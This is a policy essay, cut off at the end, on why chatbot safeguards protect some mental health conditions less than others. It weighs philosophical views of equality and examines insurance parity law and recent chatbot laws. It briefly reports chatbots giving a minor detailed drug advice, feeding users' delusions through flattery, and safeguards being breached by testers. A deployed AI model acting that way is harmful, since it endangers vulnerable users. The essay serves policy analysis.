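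One measurement also covers the harmless requests that stricter safeguards block. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote its system prompt to rule out doses, timing and drug combinations while still allowing information that could save a life in the moment. It reports a significant improvement in single-message tests. It doesn't say how many harmless drug questions the new wording blocked, but it gives figures for all 16 policy areas together. On the consumer site, the model failed on about 1.5% of harmful requests with the system prompt, compared with 3.1% without it. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%, or about one in 200, which is a real drawback but hardly a prohibitive one.

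The difficulty of judging requests is least convincing as an explanation for uneven protection when the user's intention is plain. Northeastern University reports that the researchers sometimes stated openly that a user meant to take drugs or restrict food. In one prompt, they told a chatbot that an underage girl wanted to know how to take substances. It answered at length, which ambiguity about dieting or harm reduction does not explain.

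The evidence therefore suggests that uneven protection is partly a failure of governance. Companies deliberately put suicide first, and the difficulty of building safeguards for dieting and drugs explains part of the remaining gap. Neither explains why a system would give a child detailed drug advice, and neglect is the most likely cause of failures like that one. Dated rankings of harms, staff assignments for each condition, and measured false-alarm rates could settle the question, but those records are in company files.

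### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Even if neglect explains some of the gap, a legislature has to decide what is wrong with the gap. The problem might be that some users have *less* protection than others, that the people who most need help go without it, or that some users don't have *enough*. Philosophers have developed each idea into a principle, and the three principles lead to quite different rules for developers.

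Derek Parfit separated the first two in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* People who value equality for its own sake, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians, hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. A developer who applied this idea to safeguards would see a defect in failure rates of 1% for suicide and 3% for eating disorders, however good both figures were, and would treat the gap as a reason to act. (The fit is loose, since Parfit was writing about how well people's lives go. Two users with the same failure rate may be suffering to very different degrees.)

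Parfit contrasts this with the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them. Both views usually favour helping the same people, but they do so for different reasons. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would struggle just as much if no one were below them. Similarly, someone with severe anorexia has a strong claim to help because of how badly off they are, and that claim would be no weaker if suicidal users had no protection.

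A developer who accepted the Priority View would ask how much each person stood to gain from a safeguard and how badly off they were to begin with, rather than compare failure rates. Suppose a month of work could prevent either 1,000 bad answers to people with insomnia or 300 to people with anorexia. The developer would probably choose to help the people with anorexia, even if chatbots already failed more often on insomnia. By the same reasoning, if suicidal users are the worst off, the developer might keep improving the suicide safeguards even when they are already the best, which would widen the gap in protection.

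Harry Frankfurt defended sufficiency in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. If everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, with only 40 units available. If the units are shared equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight people can save those eight.

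Safety work can have thresholds of this kind. A team that divides its time evenly among 16 conditions may end up with 16 classifiers too unreliable to use. For a developer, sufficiency means a minimum standard for each condition. Schoene and colleagues, who documented the gap, want something close to this. They call for clearly defined harm categories across conditions and matching safeguards, but not for equal failure rates.

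The weakness of sufficiency is that it ignores differences in protection once every group is above the threshold. If the permitted failure rate is 20%, a company that fails 1% of suicidal users and 19% of users with bulimia meets the standard, even if an afternoon's work would halve the second figure. Paula Casal, in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), separates the claim that reaching the threshold is important from the claim that nothing else about distribution matters. One can agree that a minimum standard is important and still think that a wide gap above it needs explaining.

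### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's lecture is also the source of the best-known argument against equality as a value in itself. It runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it always makes things better in at least one respect.
2. It is possible to remove inequality by making the better-off worse off, without benefiting anyone.
3. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not better in any respect.
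4. Therefore inequality is not bad in itself.

In Parfit's example, some people can see and others can't. Blinding the sighted would produce equality, and telic egalitarians must say that this would be better in one way. They would also have to see some good in a developer weakening its suicide safeguards until they were as poor as its safeguards for eating disorders.

The philosopher Larry Temkin, a persistent defender of equality against this argument, rejects the third premise. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), he argues that the premise is appealing because of a more general assumption, that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse *for someone*. Many people abandon that assumption in other cases. For example, if the wicked flourished in an afterlife while saints suffered, making the wicked less happy would help nobody,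 but many would say it removed an injustice. Temkin argues that if justice can matter without benefiting anyone, equality can too.

Temkin doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is one value among several and in this case the harm easily outweighs it. This view has a practical consequence for regulation, even if a sceptical legislator might reply that it gives equality little influence. Someone who values equality alongside welfare has no reason to pass a law that requires only equal protection, and would forbid developers to comply by weakening a safeguard.

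Other egalitarians avoid the objection because they care more about how people treat one another than about the pattern of outcomes. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that the aim is to end relations of contempt and domination. On this view, an unequal service can be an insult, and levelling down doesn't remove the insult. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) because it applied to everyone, but the closure still insulted Black residents.

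Disrespect was a good reason for parity in health insurance, where insurers had long treated mental illness as less real than physical illness. It is a weaker reason for parity in AI safeguards, because most suicidal users are, or could be, psychiatric patients too. Nothing suggests that developers hold people with bipolar disorder in contempt, and it is more likely that they overlooked them.

T. M. Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) offers a principle that fits this complaint better, which is that an institution that owes a benefit to everyone must show equal concern for all their interests. A town that paves the streets of one district and ignores another violates this principle unless it has a good reason, such as much higher costs in the neglected district. On this view, unequal results are suspect only when they are unexplained. It is debatable whether a private company owes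 its users what a town owes its residents. The case that it does is stronger if the company knows roughly how many of its users are in crisis each week and has already chosen to protect some of them.

Removing a service from everyone isn't always levelling down, either. Common Sense Media wants companies to build proper crisis support for teenagers or disable mental health conversations for them. If those conversations do more harm than good, disabling them benefits teenagers. If they help some and harm others, the teenagers they help would lose that help for the sake of equality.

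### Regulation that is unequal on purpose

The main alternative to parity is regulation that requires more protection where the danger is greater. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, but the four named risks don't include any mental health condition.

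Claude Fable 5 shows how unequal the resulting protection can be. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier that can block the conversation. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of hacking tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. In a public contest on a similar system, about 100,000 attempts produced two successful attacks, each limited to a single task. (The safeguards aren't impregnable. Britain's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours.)

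The same system card reports that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this by editing the system prompt and left retraining for future releases.

That difference is defensible when the harms differ so much in severity, and a simple model shows how far failure rates should then differ. For each harm category, let *n* be the number of conversations a year in which a failure could do harm, *h* the average harm of one failure, and *p* the failure rate. The expected harm is *n* × *h* × *p*. Suppose that protection costs *k* ÷ *p*, where *k* reflects how hard the category is to protect, and that this cost includes refused harmless requests. It climbs steeply as the failure rate approaches zero. Harm and cost together are then smallest when

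*p* = √(*k* ÷ (*n* × *h*)).

If two categories of harm are equally common and equally difficult to guard against, but a failure in one does 10,000 times as much harm, the failure rate in that category should be 100 times lower. Equal failure rates are best only when difficulty divided by the product of frequency and harm, *k* ÷ (*n* × *h*), is the same in both categories.

This reasoning rules out equal failure rates across all harm categories, but it doesn't justify every gap among mental health conditions. In the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers about 4.9 times as often on eating disorders as on suicide. Under the formula, this gap would be justified only if eating disorders were about 24 times as costly to protect against, relative to the harm at stake. A different cost curve would give a different number, and the prompts may not have been equally hard.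 Still, anyone who defends the gap on grounds of risk has to believe there is a difference of this kind, and can be asked for evidence of it.

One anonymous reviewer of the SIM-VAIL study, in the *Peer Review File*, would also draw a line within mental health, with clear regulation for immediate physical harm and softer guardrails for greyer cases. The reviewer notes that reassuring someone with OCD may feed the illness and that untrained friends do it all the time, but sees a good argument for expecting more from a chatbot. The proposed division is sensible, but it gives no reason to rank eating disorders and addiction below suicide, because they can also cause immediate physical harm.

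The burden of protection also depends partly on design. Anthropic admitted that its new safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but Cyber Daily's *Tall tales and code* reports that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A false alarm usually means an answer from a slightly weaker model, which is much less disruptive than a refusal. OpenAI similarly sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. A developer that says a condition is too burdensome to protect should therefore have to show that it tried these less disruptive responses.

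Risk-based regulation also depends on who ranks the risks. Fable 5 has classifiers against using Claude to build competing frontier models. Anthropic's stated reason is that faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, though it admits it is uncertain how severe that risk is. The reason may be sincere, but the safeguard also protects the company's business. When a company ranks the risks itself, outsiders can't easily tell whether it ranks a harm highly because the harm is grave or because it is bad for the company.

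### When a gap is a fault

A gap in protection is a fault if it doesn't reflect the severity of the harm, its frequency or the burden of protecting against it, and if nobody has had to justify it. Under the first condition, safeguards can be much stricter for cyberattacks than for insomnia. Protection could also be somewhat weaker for users who ask about dieting, provided the developer had measured the burden of strengthening it. But the condition rules out the pattern Canca described, in which insomnia is better guarded than bipolar disorder.

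Companies will sometimes rank harms badly, and a regulator who had seen their reasons might too. The fault is one of governance because a developer can currently leave a condition unprotected without giving any reasons. OpenAI explained its choice of psychosis and mania voluntarily. The Northeastern researchers repeatedly tried to ask the companies about the findings, and the university's news service also asked. None of the companies had replied by the time the news service published its story.

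## Which conditions the law names

A parity obligation would make developers justify weak protection only for the conditions it covers. If it covered only suicide and self-harm, a model that failed in 5% of test conversations about each would comply, even if it failed in 90% of test conversations about bipolar disorder. American insurance law has had this problem since the 1990s, when states began to list the mental illnesses that insurers had to cover on equal terms.

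### Lists in insurance law

Many early state laws covered only illnesses that legislators considered diseases of the brain. This kept costs down and reassured employers who feared paying for therapy for everyday unhappiness. New Jersey's 1999 law applied to "biologically-based mental illness" and gave as examples schizophrenia, major depression, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, autism and a few others. California's law of the same year applied to "severe mental illnesses" and had a similar list that also included anorexia and bulimia. Neither list mentioned addiction. Massachusetts left eating disorders, autism, post-traumatic stress and addiction off its list in 2000 and added them eight years later.

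New Jersey's law introduced its examples with the words "including but not limited to", so families whose children had eating disorders could argue that they qualified too. Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield, a large insurer in the state, treated eating disorders as non-biological and covered less care for them. Parents sued over hospital bills, and the dispute became one about what causes anorexia. In a 2008 settlement, Horizon agreed to cover eating disorders on the same terms as the listed illnesses.

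Health plans sometimes refused to pay for treatment even when the law named the condition. New Jersey's law named autism, but the state employees' health plan covered speech therapy only if it restored a lost ability, which excluded children who had never spoken. A state appeals court rejected that exclusion in *Micheletti v. State Health Benefits Commission* (2007). California's law named anorexia, but Blue Shield refused to pay for residential treatment until a federal appeals court ruled against the insurer in *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012).

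The federal 2008 Act, by contrast, neither lists conditions nor requires plans to cover any. A plan that covers bipolar disorder must cover it on equal terms, but it may also leave the disorder out entirely. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has limited that freedom by requiring most individual and small-employer plans to include mental health and addiction care. Large employers can still exclude conditions, subject to state law, so one that finds parity for eating disorders too expensive can level down by excluding them.

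Plans could choose which conditions to cover, so regulators had to stop them from redefining those conditions. An insurer might, for example, call autism an educational matter, which would remove it from the comparison. The 2013 regulations required definitions to follow recognised medical standards, such as the DSM, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) or state guidelines. In *A.F. v. Providence Health Plan* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon struck down an exclusion for "developmental disabilities" that an insurer had used to deny autistic children behavioural therapy. Congress confirmed in 2016 that parity applies to eating disorder benefits, including residential care. The 2024 rule, now unenforced, went further by tying the definition of mental health conditions directly to the DSM and ICD.

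An AI developer can't decline to cover bipolar disorder, because people who have it will use the chatbot anyway. But it can exclude a group of users, and some chatbot laws give it a reason to. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) argues that Connecticut's new restrictions for under-18s are so extensive that they may effectively ban offering chatbots to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 over the same concern.

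### What the chatbot statutes name

According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 US states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and Hawaii's bill awaited the governor's signature. All 12 measures impose a few duties towards every user and further duties towards minors. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that every enacted law requires a protocol for suicidal ideation or self-harm, and that only Georgia and Washington require the protocol to cover eating disorders too.

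The table lists the harms related to mental health, drugs and violence named in seven of the American laws and in the British and Australian rules.

| Law | Every user | Added for minors | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | Suicide, self-harm | None | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Suicide, self-harm | None | January 2026 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Suicide, self-harm | None | January 2027 |
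| Washington, HB 2225 | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | None | January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Suicide, self-harm, imminent violence | Disordered eating, unlawful alcohol and drug use | January 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 540 | Suicide, self-harm, threats of violence, "eating-disorder related self-harm" | None | July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | As SB 243 | Disordered eating, narcotics, alcohol | July 2027 |
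| UK, Online Safety Act | Criminal encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm | Eating disorders, harmful substances | In stages from 2025 |
| Australia, online safety codes | None | Suicide, self-harm, disordered eating | March 2026 |

None of them names bipolar disorder, psychosis or depression.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is typical of the narrower laws. It requires the operator, whoever makes the chatbot available, to have a protocol to prevent content about "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers the same harms in more detail. If a user remains suicidal after a referral, what the chatbot does next must follow a protocol that draws on clinical expertise.

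A bill's list of conditions can also get shorter before it becomes law. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) describes a proposal that covered suicidal ideation, self-harm, and physical or financial harm that users might do to others. The statute in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) covers only suicidal ideation and self-harm.

Washington and Georgia go further, but not as far as the table suggests. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable methods for identifying "expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders". A separate clause requires measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, but that clause doesn't mention eating disorders. The bill defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury", which poorly describes skipping meals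 to lose weight. A court might read the two clauses together and conclude that extreme diet advice counts. If it didn't, an operator would have to notice that a user was starving and offer a crisis referral, but this law wouldn't stop the chatbot from advising the user to eat less.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) has a similar gap. An operator must detect "eating-disorder related self-harm", but its protocol only has to prevent content that encourages "severe harm", which the law defines as significant injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The law doesn't specify whether purging is self-harm.

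California's newer statute has the opposite gap. Newsom signed it in September with OpenAI's support, and legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child towards self-harm, narcotics, alcohol or disordered eating (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). But the mandatory crisis protocol covers only suicide and self-harm. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been purging, the protocol doesn't require it to refer her to anyone.

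A statute's list of conditions also has no effect on chatbots the statute doesn't cover. In Oregon, a chatbot is an "artificial intelligence companion" only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a personal dialogue. A general-purpose assistant that rarely raises emotional topics might not qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, describes the definitions in California and Washington as broader. Lawyers disagree about Connecticut's law. DLA Piper thought it would cover almost every consumer chatbot, while Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) groups it with laws on systems that can sustain a relationship.

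In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 puts content that promotes eating disorders in the same category as content that promotes suicide or self-injury, and services must use age checks to keep children from all three. Content that encourages children to take harmful substances is in a second, slightly less strict category. The Act therefore treats these harms almost equally. But Parliament wrote it for services where people search or share content with other users, so a chatbot that offers neither can fall outside it. Australia's codes, by contrast, apply directly to companion chatbots.

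Congress has not yet passed a federal law. The House passed a package of child safety bills in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. As introduced, another Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would penalise companies whose chatbots encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, which is again the narrow list. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

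### Whether a short list steers developers

A statute that names two conditions gives a company good reason to work on those two. Under SB 243, an operator without a suicide protocol can't lawfully offer its chatbot, and a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals to the state. Suppose a safety team has time either to improve its suicide classifier or to build its first classifier for mania. The company's lawyers will have advice about the suicide classifier but probably not about mania. Since developers have to build most protection separately for each condition, protection for mania, which the law doesn't name, is delayed.

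There is little evidence so far that this has happened. The laws can't have caused the original gap, because OpenAI prioritized suicide before any of them took effect. Its 3 October 2025 update improved protection for mania and emotional reliance, ten days before Newsom signed a bill that mentioned neither. More likely, legislators and developers were responding to the same deaths. Senator Steve Padilla's office justified Adam's Law by pointing to chatbots "linked to self-harm and suicide".

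SB 243 requires operators to publish a protocol for users at risk, covering suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's written protocol covers the same three, so the statute may well have determined the protocol's scope. Whether it also affected how Anthropic assigned its engineers is unknown, and the company has since added disordered eating to the mental health chapter of its system card.

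Better evidence should arrive in 2027, when most of the laws in the table take effect. Comparing states won't help much, because developers tend to offer the same model across the country. But researchers could repeat the same tests over time and compare how protection changes for each condition. If developers respond more to statutes than to the recent lawsuits over delusions, protection should improve faster for eating disorders, which Washington and Georgia name, than for delusions. If they respond more to the lawsuits, the reverse should happen.

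### Three ways to draw the list

Most chatbot laws list the conditions they cover, so developers know what to test and regulators know what to check. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, defends a similar approach, arguing for "targeted safeguards that address documented harms" over broad bans that would cut children off from useful tools. This is reasonable because every added safeguard risks over-refusal. But a harm is documented only when somebody looks for it, and even then legislators may ignore it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its report on AI and eating disorders in 2023, and most state protocols still omit eating disorders. Lists are also slow to change. Massachusetts took eight years, which would span many generations of AI models.

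A legislature could instead refer to a diagnostic manual. California did this for insurance in 2020, replacing its list of severe illnesses with every mental health and substance use disorder in the DSM or the corresponding chapters of the ICD. Under the California law, a condition that is later reclassified stays covered if clinicians still commonly regard it as a disorder. Referring to a manual stops a company from leaving out a diagnosis because it is expensive or obscure.

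It would work less well for chatbots, which have to work from a user's messages rather than from a diagnosis on an insurance claim. Many users in trouble have no diagnosis, and Adam's Law forbids most companion chatbots from trying to diagnose a child. Regulators could get around this by testing with simulated users who have known conditions, as SIM-VAIL did. But the DSM has roughly 300 disorders, so even 60 test conversations for each would total about 18,000. Clinicians would also first have to agree on what a good answer looks like for every disorder.

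The DSM also does not classify suicidal behaviour, the harm that developers guard against most, as a disorder. The 2013 edition listed it and non-suicidal self-injury as conditions for further study, and the 2022 revision gave both codes for medical records without making either a diagnosis. A chatbot law based on the manual's list of disorders would therefore have to add suicide separately.

A law can avoid listing conditions by imposing a general duty to protect against harm of any kind. Adam's Law includes such a duty alongside its named harms. Operators must assess and reasonably mitigate the risk of any "covered harm" to a child, including foreseeable physical or financial harm. That would apply to an overdose, starvation or gambling losses.

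A coalition led by CalChamber, California's main business lobby, called defining harm one of the hardest tasks in the bill (CalChamber, 2026). The April draft covered psychological harm to a child that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", while the enacted version covers only harm that is both.

The psychological harm must also be harm "to a reasonable child". If a chatbot's enthusiasm worsens a manic episode in a 16-year-old with bipolar disorder, the operator could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed. No court has ruled on that reading, and a judge might well reject it, but if accepted, it would exclude many of the children who most need protection. The physical harm clause does not include this wording, so the general duty may protect a child with anorexia better than one with delusions.

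A general duty can also let a company choose which conditions to cover. Adam's Law requires a summary of the operator's evaluations for each covered harm, but it counts "psychological or emotional harm" as one harm. An operator could report mostly suicide tests for it, since those are the easiest to find. The law does require an operator that relies entirely on public benchmarks to explain why.

### Harms without a diagnosis

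None of the three approaches easily covers delusions that a chatbot encourages or emotional dependence on a chatbot. No American law in the table names delusions. The DSM includes delusional disorder, but a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a great discovery may not meet its criteria, and waiting until they do would defeat the purpose of a safeguard. The manual has no diagnosis for dependence on a chatbot. A general duty could cover both harms, but somebody would have to prove that the chatbot injured the user, which could be hard because the user might have enjoyed every conversation.

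Some states use a more promising method and list what the chatbot does. Connecticut's law targets companions that could prioritize validating a minor's beliefs over accuracy or safety. This provision comes closest to describing how chatbots feed delusions, although DLA Piper expects free speech challenges. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Washington's law targets output designed to make minors rely exclusively on the chatbot. At the federal level, Senator John Curtis has cited "unhealthy emotional dependence" as a reason for the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

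These provisions don't depend on a diagnosis, and testers can check transcripts for flattery. But they protect only minors, so none of them would have applied to an adult such as Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery.

A parity obligation needs more than a general duty, because a regulator can't compare protection between categories that the law hasn't separated. The law needs to list conditions, behaviours or both, and the list must be short enough to test and possible to extend. Britain's Online Safety Act is a partial model. It names the main harms to children and also covers other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number of children". Ofcom, the regulator, has used that clause to add content that promotes depression and hopelessness, without waiting for Parliament to amend the list.

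## Choosing what to compare

A list of conditions determines which safeguards a regulator must measure, but a parity obligation also requires a baseline for comparison. In insurance law, the baseline is medical and surgical care. Under the 2008 Act, a plan's restrictions on mental health and addiction care can be no stricter than the "predominant" restriction on "substantially all" medical and surgical care. Those phrases are vague, so the federal agencies defined them with formulas for charges, visit limits and other numerical restrictions.

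### The numerical test

The federal regulation *Parity in mental health and substance use disorder benefits*, published in the eCFR, requires a health plan to first sort its benefits into six classes: in-network inpatient care, out-of-network inpatient care, in-network outpatient care, out-of-network outpatient care, emergency care, and prescription drugs.

Within each class, the plan takes one type of restriction at a time. It compares copayments (fixed fees per visit) only with copayments, and annual visit limits only with annual visit limits. Each type has to pass two tests:

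1. The plan can use that type for mental health care only if it applies to at least two-thirds of medical spending in the class.
2. The level for mental health care can be no stricter than the level that applies to more than half of the medical spending subject to that type.

"Spending" here means the total that the plan expects for the coming year, including the share that patients pay.

Suppose a plan expects to spend $1,000,000 on in-network outpatient medical care, including $500,000 on care with a $20 copayment and $300,000 on care with a $40 copayment. Copayments apply to 80% of the spending, so the plan can charge a copayment for therapy. The $20 copayment applies to 62.5% of the $800,000 that carries one, so the plan can't lawfully charge more than $20 for therapy. If only $600,000 of care carried a copayment, the share would be 60%, and the plan couldn't charge one for therapy.

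Sometimes no single level covers more than half of the spending. The plan can then add up the levels, starting with the strictest, until the total exceeds half. The mildest level included becomes the maximum for therapy. In one of the regulation's examples, of the spending that carries a copayment, 12.5% is at $50, 37.5% at $20, 25% at $15 and 25% at $10. The $50 and $20 levels total exactly half, so the plan also has to include the $15 level, and $15 becomes the maximum.

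This procedure effectively finds the median medical copayment, weighted by spending. Insurance parity therefore compares mental health care with ordinary medical care, not with whichever medical treatment has the best coverage.

### How the classes change the result

The agencies explained their choice of classes in the Federal Register's *Interim Final Rules Under the Paul Wellstone and Pete Domenici Mental Health* (2010). They wrote that without classes, the test could produce "absurd results". For example, a plan might charge $100 for inpatient care and $10 for an outpatient visit. If most of its spending were on inpatient care, $100 would be the governing level, and the plan could charge $100 for an hour of therapy.

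Comparing within classes can also reveal a breach that an overall figure would hide. In another official example, a plan has a $500 deductible, the amount patients must pay before the plan contributes. The deductible applies to 70% to 100% of medical spending in each of the four inpatient and outpatient classes, but to only 60% in emergency care. The plan therefore can't apply it to psychiatric emergencies, but can apply it to other psychiatric care.

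Insurers and employers had good reason to care where the boundaries fell, because many plans charge more for specialists than for family doctors, and some count most therapists as specialists. Some commenters on the rules wanted a separate class for specialists. Suppose that the $300,000 of care with a $40 copayment in the earlier example was all specialist care. In a separate class, the $40 copayment would apply to 100% of the spending, so a $40 therapy copayment would be lawful, even though medical patients would pay the same as before. The agencies refused to create the class because it would undercut the protection that Congress intended.

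Regulators later let plans separate office visits from other outpatient care, which could change the result for the plan that had copayments on only $600,000 of its $1 million in outpatient spending. If that $600,000 was all its spending on office visits, and the other $400,000 went to surgery and laboratory tests, copayments would apply to 100% of office visits. The plan could then charge copayments for therapy. Because redrawing a class can so easily reverse the result, the regulation lists the permitted divisions and forbids plans to add their own.

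Some commenters wanted each mental health treatment paired with a medical one, such as addiction rehabilitation with physical rehabilitation. In the Federal Register's *Final Rules Under the Paul Wellstone and Pete Domenici Mental Health Parity* (2013), the agencies rejected this as unworkable because it was too hard to decide which treatments were equivalent. A rule that AI safeguards protect people as well from harms related to bipolar disorder as from suicide would need the same kind of pairing.

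### Why this part of the law worked

Most insurers complied with the numerical test fairly quickly. *Substantial Improvements to Mental Health and Substance Use Disorder Coverage*, a brief from ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, reports that in 2010 more than half of large employers' plans had stricter limits on outpatient visits for mental health or addiction care than the test allowed. In 2011, about 93% had comparable limits. The two figures come from different samples, but a separate database of plans from 2009 to 2011 also showed a substantial fall in the use of stricter limits.

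Other studies found the same trend. In 2008 and 2009, between 66% and 90% of the plans whose claims were processed by Optum, a large company that manages mental health benefits, had annual limits on inpatient or outpatient care. The median limits were 30 days and 45 visits, according to Psychiatric News (2016). A national survey of insurers, *Health Plans’ Early Response to Federal Parity Legislation*, found that annual limits specific to mental health and addiction care had almost disappeared by 2010, which is faster than ASPE's figures suggest. Copayments changed more slowly. In 2011, about one plan in five still charged more for outpatient mental health visits than the test allowed.

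Outsiders could see some of the numbers, which helped. The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, described a study that used only the information available to people shopping for insurance in two states. A quarter of the plans appeared to violate parity law. One plan's summary listed a copayment for a medical hospital stay but coinsurance, a percentage of the bill, for a psychiatric stay. Shoppers can read the copayment in a brochure, but the test also requires spending totals, which are in the plan's own records. The Maryland Psychiatric Society's *Study Finds Some State Exchange Plans Offer Unequal Coverage for Mental Health* (2015) reported that most of the apparent violations in the smaller state involved prior authorisation, which is a non-numerical limit.

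The two sides of the comparison also share a unit, since $20 is the same amount at a cardiologist's office as at a therapist's. But equal amounts don't always impose equal burdens. If a plan has separate $250 deductibles for medical care and mental health care, a patient who needs both pays $500. The agencies therefore banned separate deductibles, even where the one for mental health is lower.

Plans also had the data already, because an insurer has to forecast its spending to set premiums. They can use any reasonable method for the forecast and need to repeat the test only when something relevant changes. The two-thirds threshold came from the regulations under the 1996 Act, and the agencies kept it in 2013 partly because insurers knew how to use it. A plan that failed the test could usually comply by changing a number in its terms.

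Plans could also have complied by levelling down, for instance by raising medical copayments until $40 became the governing level. ASPE found no clear evidence that they did. One reason is probably that mental health and addiction care typically made up only 2% to 5% of a plan's costs, according to commenters to the agencies. An insurer that worsened its medical coverage to match would have angered nearly all its customers to save very little.

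The numerical test remains in force. The suspension of the 2024 rule affects only what that rule added, according to the Marsh McLennan Agency (2025), an insurance broker.

### Applying the test to chatbots

A legislature would have trouble applying this arithmetic to failure rates because a failure rate, unlike a copayment, varies with the test conversations, as GPT-5.2's did on suicide. Even if everyone agreed on the conversations, the result would still depend on which harm category was chosen as the reference.

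Suppose a developer protects 2 of 16 conditions well, roughly the pattern Schoene and colleagues found. Weak protection can be treated like the copayment, a burden the law permits only where it is normal in the reference category.

- If the reference is the two well-protected conditions, weak protection applies to neither of them. The developer is in breach on all the other 14.
- If the reference is all 16 conditions, weak protection applies to 14 of them, or 87.5%. That is more than two-thirds, so weak protection is the norm and the developer complies.

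The chatbot and its test results are identical in both cases. Comparing each condition with all 16 is partly circular, because the condition is included in the standard it is compared with. Leaving it out makes little difference, since weak protection would still apply to 13 of the other 15 conditions, or 87%.

The two-thirds threshold would also give developers a reason to stop improving protection partway. If a developer protected five of the 16 conditions well, the other 11, or 69%, would have weak protection, and the developer would comply. If it then improved protection for a sixth condition, the weakly protected share would fall to 62.5%, and the developer would be in breach on the remaining ten.

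This calculation counts every condition equally, whereas insurance law weights medical care by spending. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to weight each condition by the number of users at risk. If suicide and self-harm accounted for more than a third of at-risk users, weak protection would apply to fewer than two-thirds of them, and the developer with two well-protected conditions would be in breach even when all 16 conditions are compared. OpenAI has published no user figures for most conditions, so nobody outside the company can work out the result of the weighted test.

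Insurance law avoids these problems because its reference category, medical care, is separate from the care it protects. It has never required equality among mental health conditions. If $20 is the governing level, a plan can charge $10 for depression therapy and $20 for eating disorder therapy and still pass the numerical test. The 2024 rule came closest to protecting each condition individually, by requiring plans to cover a standard treatment for every mental health condition they covered at all. In one of its examples, a plan pays for autism screening outside its network but not for therapy. This violates the rule only because the plan covers a full range of medical treatment outside its network, and its coverage of depression or anorexia doesn't affect the result.

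A duty to protect mental health conditions equally would therefore go further than American parity law ever has. Regulators could still borrow that law's idea of classes and compare explicit requests separately from indirect signs, since chatbots handle explicit requests much better. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when the danger is explicit and 50% of the time when it is hidden, for every condition. If 90% of the suicide tests are explicit but only 20% of the eating disorder tests are, the overall failure rates will be 6.8% and 40.4%. The model protects both groups equally well within each class, so the whole gap comes from the mix of tests.

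Separate classes for explicit requests, indirect signs and long conversations would prevent that mistake. But they would also hide that some illnesses are harder to recognise, so a regulator should look at results for each class and for a realistic mix of all three. The regulator should also define the classes itself, since a developer could otherwise choose ones that favour it, as insurers hoped to do with specialists.

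### Three possible references

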